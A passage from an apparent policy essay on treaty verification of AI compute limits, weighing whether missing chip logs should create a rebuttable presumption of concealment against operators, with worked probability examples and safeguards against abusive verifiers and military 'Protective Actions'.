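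The operator should not get a clean record for the 24 chips either. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing groups of AI agents, lists which records have been deleted and who wrote them. Deletion can widen the range of possible findings but cannot turn a breach into a clean result. For the 24 chips, the verifier would record a range from zero to 1.9 × 10²³ operations.

### Presumption or burden on the verifier

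The fourth grade creates a rebuttable presumption against the operator. The alternative is to make the verifier prove concealment at every grade.

The main argument for the presumption is that the operator controls most of the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how companies in court cases cite trade secrecy and demand that the other side justify its requests for evidence, while withholding the information it needs to do so. A chip operator could similarly refuse to hand over its job schedules because the verifier had not shown a need for them, even though only the schedules could show that need.

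American law already has a rule of this kind for manufacturing patents. Once a patent holder has made an initial case, the accused manufacturer has to prove that it used a different process. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes the same burden shift for AI developers accused of copyright infringement, because they alone hold the training records. The fourth grade likewise requires the verifier to prove the excess and the pattern or breach before the burden shifts.

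The main argument against the presumption is that an innocent operator may be unable to disprove it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that an institution should have to support any inference it draws about someone, because that person may lack the means to refute it. The judges in the Lucia de Berk case asked her why so many of her patients had died. Green and colleagues report that she could offer nothing to help herself, but that independent experts later found many possible causes. A chip operator may likewise not know why 60 boards failed if the maker has not yet discovered a defect.

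The rule should therefore let an operator rebut the presumption by showing what the chips did, even if the operator can't show why they failed. Recovered logs or readings from an independent power meter would be enough.

How well the presumption works depends on how many honest operators can rebut it. Take 100 cases like this one as it stood before the laboratory's result, of which 43 involve concealment and 57 are honest. Suppose 90% of the honest operators and 20% of the concealing ones can rebut the presumption. The verifier then rules against about 34 concealing operators and six honest ones. If only half of the honest operators can rebut it, the verifier rules against 28 or 29 of them, along with the same 34 concealing operators. If the verifier has to prove intent instead and can do so in a quarter of the concealment cases, it catches only about 11 concealing operators but should make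 few false findings.

The effect of presuming concealment depends on the standard of proof the operator must meet to rebut it. With the probability of concealment at 43%, honest loss is already more likely than not, so the presumption would change nothing if the operator only had to show that. If the operator must instead show a 75% probability of honest loss, a common estimate of the "clear and convincing" standard, it needs evidence that is a little over twice as probable under honest loss as under concealment. The laboratory's result is ten times as probable under honest loss, so it is easily enough. But if the prior probability of honest loss were 10%, the same result would raise it only to just over 50%, and the operator would lose.

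On balance, a presumption is justified in the fourth grade, with the 75% standard, if the operator had a practical way to preserve the evidence, such as the ten-day hold, and the presumption is narrow. The verifier may presume that the chips did undeclared work at full speed and count that work towards a limit, but may not presume that they trained a forbidden model. If the verifier already holds copies of the hashes and independent power readings, the operator no longer controls most of the evidence, so the burden of proof could stay with the verifier.

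The presumption should not extend to criminal trials of the operator's staff. The International Criminal Court's statute forbids placing the burden of proof on the accused, as *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) explains. Defendants at the court must give notice of an alibi but do not have to prove their innocence. An agreement on usage logs could similarly require an engineer to offer an explanation but not to prove it.

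### Small operators, powerful states and abusive verifiers

An operator with 500 chips would expect one missing log a quarter. If failures were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would set the operator's threshold at six missing logs, and one dead server with eight chips would exceed that. The verifier should therefore count a server failure as a single event. A small operator may also be unable to afford laboratory work, so the verifier could pay for it when the fleet is below a certain size.

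Exempting small operators is simpler but gives larger ones a reason to split up their chips. Scher and colleagues exempt groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s, and forbid owners from dividing a larger cluster to qualify. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. If the limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient, more small operators will be able to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make enforcement more expensive.

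Powerful states may refuse to let anyone else judge them. The draft treaty's Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China and would need consensus for any inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. But each would run its own verification and receive all the data the treaty's technical body collects, so it could decide for itself what a shortfall meant. Between two such states, a presumption would work mainly as an agreement about how each may respond to the other's missing logs.

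A state may accept switching off the affected chips more easily than a finding of guilt, because it would not have to admit anything. It could also offer inspectors more access, which Scher and Thiergart think can often replace technical checks that don't exist yet. There are limits to how much the other parties can demand. Shavit warns that, judging by the history of arms control, the strictest possible verification may make states less likely to comply.

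A verifier can abuse these powers too. A rival state could use repeated investigations to learn trade secrets, or demand a pause to slow a competitor. Pausing 100,000 H100s for 30 days would cost their owner about $212 million in lost rent. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 inspections of suspected sites in a country each year, by inspectors both sides have approved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They note that in nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency does the checking and leaves enforcement mainly to states.

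As further safeguards, the verifier could compensate an operator for a pause if the investigation clears the operator, and the parties could set the prior in advance so that the verifier could not raise it for a country it disliked.

The draft treaty also permits "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort when there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of it. The Executive Council reviews each action, but a review cannot undo a strike. A presumption about missing logs should never count as evidence for a strike. Even if the probability of concealment were 43%, a state that attacked on this evidence would hit an honest operator more often than a concealing one.
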